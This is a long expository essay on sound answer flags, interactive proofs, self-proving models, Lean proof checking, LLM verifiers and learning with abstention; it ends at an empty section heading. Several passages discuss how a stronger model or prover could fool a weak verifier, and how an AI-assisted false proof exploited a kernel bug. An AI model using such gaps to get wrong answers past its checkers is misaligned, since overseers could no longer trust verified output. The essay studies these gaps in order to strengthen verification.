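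Suppose that a fast self-knowingly correct algorithm answers "maybe" with probability at most 1/*n*³ on strings of length *n* drawn from this distribution. If any string of length *n* gets a "maybe", a program can find the first one in alphabetical order by running the algorithm on one string after another. The program needs only *n* and some fixed code, so the string's complexity is at most log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* plus a constant, and its probability is at least a constant times 1/(*n*(log₂ *n*)²). For large *n*, this is more than 1/*n*³, which contradicts the assumed bound. So no long input gets a "maybe", and a table can store the answers to the finitely many short ones that do. A low enough "maybe" rate under the universal distribution thus yields a fast algorithm that works on every input.

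Bogdanov and Trevisan state the theorem for algorithms that may err without warning. They must assume that the problem is decidable, because finding the first error requires computing the right answers. This assumption is unnecessary for an algorithm with a sound flag, because the search only has to find an input on which the algorithm answers "maybe".

The theorem implies little about inputs of practical size. The constant in the probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the algorithm's code. For 1,000 bits of code it is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the contradiction appears only when *n* has more than 150 digits.

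The universal distribution is so demanding because it gives some weight to everything that a computable distribution could produce. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, it makes every string at least as probable as any given computable distribution does, up to a constant factor. The bound *K*δ therefore applies, with *K* about 2ᵇ if the shortest description of the other distribution has *b* bits. A low "maybe" rate under the universal distribution would carry over to every computable one, but the bound would be about a million times larger for a 20-bit description and 10³⁰ times larger for a 100-bit description. But no algorithm can compute the universal probabilities exactly, so nobody could measure a "maybe" rate under them by sampling.

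Complexity theorists usually consider only distributions that a fast program can sample from, because these should include any natural source of inputs. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow showed that a problem is easy on average under every such distribution exactly when some algorithm solves it in time at most exponential in the input's computational depth, up to a polynomial factor. Computational depth is the difference between the length of the input's shortest description that a program can unpack in polynomial time and the length of its shortest description of any kind. Their result depends on a strong assumption about replacing randomised algorithms with deterministic ones. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes the result and gives a version without that assumption.

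A random string has little depth, because no description of either kind is much shorter than the string itself. Goldberg and colleagues note that for a typical string of length *n*, the difference between the two description lengths is only of order log *n*, which makes the running time polynomial. A string of zeros is also shallow, since it can be computed quickly from its short description. The first string on which the algorithm answers "maybe" may be very deep. Its description is short, but the obvious way to compute the string from it is to run the algorithm on up to 2ⁿ strings. Fast programs rarely produce deep strings, so an algorithm can be slow or answer "maybe" on deep strings and still have high coverage on any source of inputs that a fast program could imitate.

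## Answers accepted by an independent verifier

Homan and Hemaspaandra remark that a fast checker can give any guesser a sound flag, as with satisfiability. This also holds when the guesser is a language model. The model cannot influence the check, so only correct certificates pass.

The guesser does affect the coverage, but even a perfect guesser can only cover the "yes" answers. A satisfying assignment proves a formula is satisfiable, but failing to find one doesn't prove it is unsatisfiable, so every unsatisfiable formula gets a "maybe". Nearly all the random formulas with 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses discussed earlier are unsatisfiable, so coverage on them would be close to zero.

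For Dodgson scores, this gap affects nearly every election. A list of 22 swaps proves that a score is at most 22, and anyone can check it by making the swaps and recounting. But nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that 21 swaps would be too few. A program with correct answers to NP questions could find the score by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With 100 voters and four candidates, the range is 0 to 300, so nine questions are enough. According to Homan and Hemaspaandra, computing a score seems to require about logarithmically many such questions, with later questions depending on earlier answers. If some fixed number were enough for elections of every size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Checking a single certificate therefore seems insufficient to verify that a score is exactly right.

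### Checking by asking questions

A verifier can check some claims that have no known short certificate by asking the prover questions it can't predict. Suppose a prover claims that no relabelling of one graph's vertices turns it into a second graph. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, and the prover can only guess. A false claim has a one in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of surviving 20 such questions.

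Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an interactive proof. Adi Shamir showed that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has one. That includes finding Dodgson winners, because a program can try one set of swaps after another, reusing the same memory. But the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI model has.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, put a trained model in the prover's place. The verifier *V* is an ordinary program that people write and analyse by hand. Given an input *x* and a proposed answer *y*, it questions the prover and then accepts or rejects *y*. Its soundness error *s* is a limit that applies to every input *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every prover *P*:

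$$\Pr[V\text{ accepts }y\text{ after questioning }P]\le s.$$

The prover may know exactly how *V* works and have unlimited computing power. *V* must also be complete, meaning that some honest prover can get it to accept the right answer on every input.

The promise about the model is of a different kind. A model *P*_θ is β-Self-Proving under an input distribution μ if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P_\theta(x)}[V\text{ accepts }y\text{ after questioning }P_\theta]\ge\beta.$$

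If an accepted answer counts as flagged "definitely", coverage is at least β. The model's accuracy under μ is at least β − *s*, because the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most *s*. Retraining the model, or even sabotaging it, can change how often *V* accepts but cannot raise *s*. Homan and Hemaspaandra's work likewise separates how often an algorithm says "definitely" from whether those answers are correct.

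The match is exact only if *s* is zero, as it is for a certificate checker. Otherwise the selective error can be as high as *s*/β, which rises as coverage falls. With *s* at one in a million and 90% coverage, at most about one accepted answer in 900,000 is wrong. If a distribution shift cut coverage to one in 100,000, the limit would rise to 10%, even though the verifier would be no easier to fool on any single question. Running the whole check twice with fresh random choices, and accepting only if both runs accept, lowers *s* to one in a trillion.

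### What a small model learned to prove

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer with 6.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. A proof consists of two more whole numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the proof is 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor is larger. Division confirms that 53 divides both, and a verifier that checks both the equation and the division never accepts a wrong answer.

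They trained the model with a method they call Transcript Learning, in which it imitates records of conversations that ended in acceptance. An annotated version of the method adds the intermediate steps of the calculation that produces the proof. These are the results per 10,000 questions, next to a model trained only to answer:

| Training | Right and proved | Right but not proved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
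| Answers only | 0 | 9,980 | 20 |
| Transcripts | 6,030 | 3,850 | 120 |
| Annotated transcripts | 9,670 | 190 | 140 |

Although the model with annotated transcripts is the least accurate of the three, it is the most useful to someone who needs every answer to be right. With this model, 330 answers need to be settled another way, compared with all 10,000 for the answers-only model. The large gap between the two transcript models also shows that giving right answers and proving them are separate skills.

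Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly and without error, so the task doesn't need a neural network. Amit and colleagues stress that the verifier should be more efficient than the honest prover, because otherwise it could do the computation itself. Their experiment is evidence that a model can learn to produce proofs for a fixed verifier, but not that it can do so on tasks where a verifier would save much work.

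Transcript Learning needs a supply of accepted conversations to copy. The paper's other training method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, does not. The model talks to the verifier, and training reinforces whatever led to acceptance, so the model must already succeed occasionally to learn. Amit and colleagues note that a later version of this idea, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, is now widely used to train large language models. A user benefits from the flag only if the verifier also checks the finished model's answers. Without that check, the training may have made the model more accurate, but its individual answers carry no guarantee.

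### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, AI systems now use sound verifiers on hard problems. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean dates from 2013 and has a large library of checked mathematics that others can build on. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

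On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with claimed progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) confirms that the three withdrawn manuscripts had none.

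A proof checker can catch a sign error that a tired reader would miss. But the three withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. All three trace back to a single error, and about 55% of the papers had no code, so the error had a better than even chance of turning up in a paper without code even if code made no difference to reliability. The main reason to trust a checked proof is how the kernel works.

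That reason has limits, because the kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 the developers released Lean (2026) version 4.32.2 to fix a bug that allowed a false statement to be accepted as proved if the code was specially constructed. Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture (a famous open problem about whole numbers) that relied on the bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, he had made it with AI assistance, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a formal report. Running a separately written checker as well gives some protection, because a false proof then has to exploit a flaw in both the kernel and the second checker.

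Users also have to run the check, which can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Kevin Buzzard of the Xena Project to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer quickly ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

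### A proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker certifies a formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement matches the meaning of the original question. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because it lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

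This mistake would do little harm, because a false statement has no proof for the kernel to accept. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If a definition is accidentally so strict that no object satisfies it, then every claim that all such objects have some property is true and trivial to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, and the flag would be correct for the theorem as formalized, but not for the theorem that was intended.

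Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that had Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem corresponds to the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is a substantial result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The presence of Lean code therefore does not guarantee that the whole paper is correct.

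An expert can often compare the two statements at a glance, but not if the formal one rests on a long chain of new definitions. In November 2026, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry, depended on over 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library. The AI company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reported not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement was right. That is reasonable for a complete list, since a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. A proof would be much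 less reassuring if a faulty definition could make the theorem easier to prove.

Software can stop the prover from changing the statement. A Lean tool called Comparator takes one file with the statement to be proved and another with the proposed solution. It checks that the solution proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. A person still has to get the statement right. According to Lean's reference manual, any successful check is meaningful only if the reader believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

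For a theorem, a few experts can do this comparison once, and everyone can then rely on it. For an everyday question, such as whether a contract protects a tenant, the user would need a new formal statement each time, and writing one may be harder than answering the question. If a language model does the translation, the verifier's guarantee doesn't cover translation errors.

### Language models as verifiers

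Since most questions have no formal statement, developers also use language models to check the answers of other language models. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) bases this check on the structure of an interactive proof. One model, the prover, picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and defends it with three to five specific claims. Another model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim and waits for a reply. An answer counts as high-confidence if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

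They tested the method on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. Coverage, the share of questions given high-confidence answers, was 77%, and 84.2% of those answers were right. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 percentage points lower, so the verdict helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But about 24 high-confidence answers were wrong.

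A stricter pairing, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini, reached 97.6% accuracy at 43% coverage, or about two errors in 85 answers. If those 85 are a random sample of similar questions, the true selective error could be as high as about 8%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set of expert-level questions, the answers accepted by some weaker pairs of models were no more accurate than the rejected ones, and sometimes less. Sedoc and colleagues think this happened because the verifiers lacked the subject knowledge to find the flaw in a bad argument or recognise a good one. A user could not tell these acceptances from reliable ones, and only testing on questions with known answers would reveal the problem.

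Sedoc and colleagues state that their method has no formal soundness. In an interactive proof, the limit on false acceptances applies to every prover, including one that searches for errors the verifier misses. Nobody has established such a limit for a general-purpose language model. The measured accuracy of accepted answers applies to one set of questions and one prover, and a different prover might find wrong arguments that this verifier accepts.

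Training the verifier does not remove the difficulty. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) consider a trusted but weak model that learns to judge whether a stronger model's code meets its specification. Minimising the average error in training is meant to produce a verifier that is usually right, even if the stronger model can fool it with particular programs. For safety-critical uses, Hammond and Adam-Day would prefer to minimise the worst-case error, so that no program has much chance of fooling the verifier. But training can measure the worst-case error only on the examples it includes. A verifier that makes no errors on a million training examples might still accept a faulty program it was not trained on.

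### Checks with a known chance of catching an error

The structure of some tasks provides a bound on false acceptances. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who checks a language model's claim piece by piece. Their bound holds for any strategy the model might use, as long as each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim and a known chance of human error.

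One example is a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/20. The organiser would need 90 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 1%, far more than the 20 needed to check every requirement. Random checks save effort only when a false claim must be wrong in many places. If a faulty schedule had to violate half of the requirements, seven checks would be enough.

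Matrix multiplication has a test with this property. To check a claim that *AB* = *C* for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. Ordinary matrix multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while each test takes about three million. Twenty tests therefore take about 6% as many multiplications, and a wrong product passes all of them less than one time in a million.

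Human error can cause a verifier to reject true claims. Suppose an honest model and a careful person together complete each check correctly 99% of the time, and one failed check leads to rejection. A true claim that needs 20 passed checks may then be accepted only about 82% of the time. Adding checks improves soundness but reduces coverage. Zhang and colleagues allow a language model to act as the checker only if someone can bound its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. Their simulations with language-model checkers used the same method and benchmarks as those of Sedoc and colleagues, and the results again varied with the task and the pair of models.

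### Which tasks have efficient proofs

An interactive proof is practical for AI answers only if an honest prover can run in polynomial time and the verifier needs much less time than the prover. Proofs with both properties are called doubly efficient, and cryptographers have built them for many computations that a program specifies completely. These proofs let a user check that a remote computer ran a long calculation correctly.

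Many AI tasks also depend on something that no program specifies, such as human judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat these judgements as answers from an oracle, a black box that both the prover and the verifier can consult. They aim to let the verifier confirm a result that depends on thousands of judgements while asking for only a few. Their approach uses only one prover, whereas earlier proposals have two AI models debate each other and must assume that the models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

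Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan established that no such method can work for every task of this kind. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore study "robust" computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the judgements change. One of their protocols needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε, however many the full computation uses. For a result that tolerates changes to 1% of 100,000 judgements, that is about 100 judgements, multiplied by factors the formula omits. This protocol is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. Other protocols in the paper are secure against any prover but take more work to verify.

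The condition excludes some tasks where people most want a guarantee. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages, a single changed judgement can turn "correct" into "incorrect", so ε must be below 1/1,000 and the verifier would need at least about 1,000 judgements.

They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people about the same point and taking the majority view. This helps against scattered mistakes, but it does not make the contract robust in their sense. With five opinions on each passage, changing three of the 5,000 opinions can flip the verdict, so the share of changed opinions that can be tolerated is even smaller than before. The method suits questions such as whether most customer complaints in a large file are about delivery, if the result isn't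 close.

The other positive result requires no robustness and only one consultation of the oracle, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a function with a simple algebraic form. A database can be converted into that form, though nothing suggests that human judgement can be.

### A question that forces a "maybe"

Even with unlimited time and perfect formal statements, no answerer can have both a sound flag and full coverage on all questions about programs. Suppose a program *H* takes the text of any program, always finishes, and outputs whether that program will eventually stop, along with a flag that is always sound. We can then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own text. If *H* outputs ("stops", "definitely"), *D* loops forever. Otherwise, *D* stops.

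If *H* outputs ("stops", "definitely"), *D* runs forever, and if *H* outputs ("runs forever", "definitely"), *D* stops. The flagged answer is wrong in both cases. Since the flag is sound, *H* must output "maybe", and *D* therefore stops. *H* can still give the right answer by outputting ("stops", "maybe").

The same construction works when the question is decidable. Suppose *H* always finishes within ten minutes, and *D* runs *H* to check whether *D* will stop within an hour. *D* does stop, shortly after *H* returns "maybe", and anyone can confirm this by running *D*. Another answerer can give the correct answer and flag it "definitely", but it will have its own version of *D* that it can't settle. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes a related weakness in any verifier that certifies itself, since an error in its code could lead it to approve that code.

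In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan use this kind of argument to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence all at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human ability. A person who assumes that *H* is safe can prove in a few lines that *D* stops, but *H* cannot claim that it does. They also prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network.

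The proof is correct, but the definition of general intelligence is very demanding. A system fails it if it does worse than people on a single question, even one constructed to defeat that system. People fail the same kind of test, since nobody can correctly answer "yes" or "no" to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", although an onlooker can easily describe what happens. The human advantage also depends on the assumption that *H* is safe, because the short proof that *D* stops fails if *H* sometimes makes false claims.

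The argument also requires *H* to be a fixed program that gives the same output every time. If *H* is a language model that samples its answers at random, *D* might stop on one run and loop on the next, so "Does *D* stop?" would have no single right answer. *D* also has to contain *H* or be able to call it. If *H* is a model with a trillion parameters, a program containing a copy of it would be far too long for the model to read as a question. *D* could call the model over the internet instead, but *D*'s behaviour would then change whenever the developer updated the model.

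In *On the Consistent Reasoning Paradox of Intelligence and Optimal Trust in AI* (2024), Alexander Bastounis and colleagues study AI systems that reason consistently, meaning that they can handle equivalent questions in any wording. They prove that for some problems, including some in basic arithmetic, any such system that always answers will give wrong answers infinitely often. A system that doesn't have to handle every wording can get the same problems right. The researchers infer that a trustworthy AI that reasons consistently must be able to say "I don't know".

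The difficulty of a question can depend on its wording. Let *k* be 1 if a certain program stops and 0 if it doesn't. The question "Is *k* equal to 1?" is equivalent either to "Is 1 equal to 1?" or to "Is 0 equal to 1?". A system that receives only the plain versions will always be right, but one that must also answer the disguised version for every program would have to solve the halting problem. If it always answered and made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

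This result depends heavily on what "equivalent" means. Recognising that "Tell me the time" and "What is the time?" are the same request takes ordinary language skill, but recognising that two descriptions define the same number can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. A system could be consistent in the everyday sense without being able to recognise every equivalence of the second kind. A system that errs "infinitely often" may also still err rarely, since infinitely many errors can be a vanishing share of all inputs.

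Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, detecting wrong answers is strictly harder than solving the problems. For satisfiability, detecting wrong answers seems to be easier than solving, so their theorem does not rule out useful verifiers, but it means a developer has to show that one exists for each kind of task.

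## Models that learn when they cannot be wrong

For most questions, nobody has written a verifier, so developers usually have only examples with known answers and a model that learns from them. Such a model can still have a sound flag if the right answers follow some rule in a known, limited class.

Suppose a type of machine part works below some unknown temperature and fails at or above it. Engineers find that parts work at 40, 55 and 70 degrees and fail at 90 and 120. Any cut-off above 70 and no higher than 90 fits these results. With any of these cut-offs, a part works at 60 degrees and fails at 100, so a model can flag those answers "definitely". At 80 degrees the answer depends on the cut-off, so the model has to output "maybe".

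The same method applies to any class of rules. The learner keeps every rule that fits all the examples, flags an answer "definitely" where the remaining rules all agree, and abstains elsewhere. If the class contains the true rule and the examples are labeled correctly, the learner never discards the true rule, so any answer the remaining rules agree on is right, even for an input unlike any of the examples. The input distribution affects only how often the learner answers.

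### Coverage for a single cut-off

Suppose *n* labelled temperatures and one new temperature come independently from the same distribution. The new one gets a "maybe" only if it lies between the highest temperature at which a tested part worked and the lowest at which one failed.

Now consider all *n* + 1 temperatures together with their true answers. If the new temperature gets a "maybe", it must be either the highest of the *n* + 1 at which parts work or the lowest at which they fail. At most two temperatures can hold these positions. Since all *n* + 1 came from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the new one, so

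$$\Pr[\text{"maybe"}]\le\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With 999 examples, the model abstains on at most 0.2% of questions, averaged over possible sets of examples. This bound does not depend on the cut-off or on the shape of the distribution, but an unlucky set of examples can make the model abstain more often.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument to a stream of questions in which the model learns the right answer after each response. Adding up the bounds gives at most about 2 ln *T* expected abstentions in *T* questions, or about 28 for a million questions.

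If later questions all fall between 70 and 90 degrees and the model gets no new examples, it abstains on every one. The earlier bounds on the "maybe" rate under a distribution shift also apply here.

### Three versions of the guarantee

The standard goal in learning theory, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is a rule that is "probably approximately correct". With high probability over the examples, the learned rule errs on only a small share of new inputs, but nothing indicates which ones. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, asked for more. Their learner produces a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and it must meet two conditions:

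- **Reliable:** every "Yes" and every "No" is right, on every input.
- **Probably almost always useful:** with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a share ε of new inputs.

The learner must also run in polynomial time. These requirements are close to Homan and Hemaspaandra's definition, except that the learner abstains less often as the number of examples grows, rather than as the inputs get longer.

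Rivest and Sloan's method needs a class of formulas small enough to list. To teach a complicated rule, such as who counts as a dependant for US income tax, a teacher splits it into simple steps and gives examples of one step at a time. For each step, the learner lists all the simple formulas that fit the examples. The finished program answers "Yes" or "No" only if the formulas in every list agree. If the formulas in a list disagree, the disagreement shows which step needs more examples.

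*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution and lets an adversary choose each one. The learner sees the right answer after every "I don't know". All its other answers must be accurate, except that the whole run may fail with probability at most δ. The learner may say "I don't know" at most a fixed number of times, however long the run.

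One of their examples is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. The learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. Each time the learner answers "I don't know", it sees what happens, which rules out at least one pair. It therefore gives that answer at most 379 times, although more than a million different groups could turn up.

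An infinite class can also have a small limit on "I don't know" answers. If a cost is a fixed weighted sum of *d* known quantities, and observations are exact, a model needs at most *d* such answers to work out every other cost. But no limit exists for learning a cut-off on a continuous scale, because an adversary can keep asking about points in the gap where the cut-off could still lie. When the questions were random, a model learning a cut-off abstained only about 28 times in a million.

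El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, returned to random inputs and required zero selective error with certainty, whatever the distribution and whichever rule in the class is true. They proved that no method meeting this requirement has higher coverage than the agreement method. A method with higher coverage would have to answer some question on which two of the remaining rules disagree. Both rules fit the examples, so either could be the true one, and the answer would be wrong under one of them. According to *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015), this result does not rule out a method that abstains less but has zero error only with high probability.

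### What a sound flag costs

For a finite class of |*F*| rules and *m* random examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage of the agreement method is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 1,000 rules and δ = 1%, this guarantees 99% coverage after about 69,800 examples. An ordinary learner that picks any rule that fits the data needs about 1,150 examples to guarantee 99% accuracy, because its bound contains ln |*F*| instead of |*F*|.

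For some classes of rules, a learner that may never be wrong must answer "I don't know" more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 items is faulty, and each rule in the class names a different item as the faulty one. Learning that an item is sound rules out only that item, so the learner must answer "I don't know" for every new item until it has seen the faulty one or only one item is left. A learner that always guesses "not faulty" would be wrong about only one item. Li and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a rule requires several of *n* yes-or-no conditions to hold together. A learner that may guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) "I don't know" answers.

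### Where coverage collapses

With an infinite class, the agreement method may never flag anything new. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for linear rules, which in two dimensions use a straight line to separate the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs. In their example, all inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true line runs between them. However many examples the learner has, some line separates any new point from the examples on its own arc and groups it with the other arc. That line and the true line both fit the examples but classify the new point differently, so the method can't flag it. Coverage is therefore zero, although any line that fits many examples would classify nearly every new point correctly.

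Linear rules do better when the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Coverage then tends to 100% as the number of examples grows. Leaving out constants, El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound on the abstention rate is (ln *m*)^(*d*²)/*m* for *m* examples and *d* measured features. With two features and a million examples, this expression is about 0.04. With ten features it is about 10¹⁰⁸, and bringing it below 1 would take more than 10²⁸⁰ examples.

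The star number of a class determines whether the class has a coverage guarantee that holds for every distribution. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a base rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the base rule on that input and none of the others. Hanneke showed in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate after *m* examples is at most a constant times (*s* + ln(1/δ))/*m*, where *s* is the star number.

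The star number is 2 for a single cut-off but infinite for intervals, where the answer is "yes" only inside some range. If every example so far has been a "no", a tiny interval around the next question still fits the data, so the learner has to abstain on every new question. Someone who wants to detect a fault that has never occurred in the training data faces the same problem.

### Questions that differ from the examples

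The agreement method stays sound when the questions come from a new source, but its coverage is low for many useful classes. Later work allows some wrong answers in order to increase coverage.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow any questions, including inputs that an adversary picks after inspecting the trained model. They assume that the true rule belongs to a class with a finite VC dimension, that the same rule applies to examples and questions, and that the learner receives a whole batch of questions before it has to flag any answer. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a cut-off and 3 for straight lines in the plane.

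The batch is necessary because an adversary who finds one error can repeat that question endlessly. A dense cluster of questions in a batch suggests this is happening, but a learner that sees questions one at a time cannot detect it.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first picks a rule *h* that fits the examples. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with *h* on all the examples but disagrees with it on many of the questions. It abstains on the questions where the two differ, and repeats the search on the rest until it finds no such rule. The true rule is a candidate in this search, so the search cannot end while *h* is wrong on many of the remaining questions. Rejectron rarely abstains on ordinary questions because it never rejects any of the examples, which come from the same distribution.

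With *n* examples, *n* questions and VC dimension *d*, both error and wrongful abstention are at most about

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2 2n}{n}},$$

apart from a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. For *d* = 10 and *n* = 1,000,000, ε is about 2%. At most 2% of the batch then consists of wrong answers that the model did not withhold, and at most another 2% consists of questions that the adversary left alone but the model rejected. The number of rejections among the adversary's own questions has no such limit.

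The 2% is a share of all questions, so the selective error could be as high as 20% if the model answers only a tenth of them.

*Testable learning*, a related approach, makes one decision for the whole batch. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner may refuse to produce a rule only if it detects a shift. If it produces one, the guarantee limits that rule's error on the new distribution. This assumes that some rule in the class does well on both distributions, and the guarantee weakens as the smallest sum of a rule's two error rates grows. If a rule in the class has 1% error on the old inputs and 2% on the new ones, the smallest sum is at most 3%. Without some connection like this between the two distributions, the learner could learn nothing about the new inputs from the examples.

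### Questions that arrive one at a time

Goel and colleagues study a stream of random inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of unmarked inputs. They assume that one rule in the class answers every input correctly and that the learner receives the right answer after each input, even if it abstained. They bound the total number of wrong answers and the number of abstentions on random inputs, but do not penalize abstentions on inserted inputs.

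Allowing the learner a few mistakes can restore the coverage that the agreement method loses on intervals. Suppose the "yes" inputs form at most *d* intervals. If the nearest known inputs on both sides of a new input have the same answer, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains. Each mistake reveals a new interval or a new gap, so the learner makes at most *d* mistakes. On random inputs, the expected number of abstentions grows only like *d* log *T*.

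For general classes, Goel and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the distribution of the random inputs. Their algorithm measures how much the remaining rules can disagree by the probability that they can label *k* random inputs in every possible way. For each question, it considers how much of that probability each answer would leave. If both answers would leave at least 60%, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it chooses the answer that would leave more. If that answer is wrong, the right one lowers the probability by more than 40%, which can only happen a limited number of times.

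The task is harder when the learner doesn't know the distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that, for some class of VC dimension 1, the total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must then grow at least as fast as √*T*. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extended this to a trade-off between mistakes and wrongful abstentions. For example, in a million rounds, some adversary can force any learner into an expected 31 mistakes or 500 wrongful abstentions. The same paper gave the first algorithm for all classes of finite VC dimension, with a setting that trades mistakes against abstentions. The last row of the table shows the balanced setting. The rows for an unknown distribution omit constants and logarithmic factors.

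| Class of rules | Distribution of random inputs | Mistakes | Wrongful abstentions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension *d* | Known | *d*² log *T* | 6*d* | Goel and colleagues |
| VC dimension 1 | Unknown | √*T* | √*T* | Goel and colleagues |
| Straight lines in the plane | Unknown | *T*^(2/3) | *T*^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| VC dimension *d* | Unknown | *T*^(3/4) | *d*² *T*^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |

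For *d* = 10 and a million rounds, the first row allows about 1,400 mistakes and 60 wrongful abstentions. In the last row, *T*^(3/4) is about 32,000, or 3.2% of the rounds. That result also requires the adversary to fix the inserted inputs in advance. Yu and Blanchard have a similar guarantee against an adversary who reacts to the learner, but only for linear rules and other classes with enough structure. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) extends the lower bound to classes of any VC dimension *d*.

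These theorems limit how many answers are wrong over a long run but do not guarantee that any single answer is correct, so the flag is no longer sound in Homan and Hemaspaandra's sense.

### Whether the premises hold for neural networks

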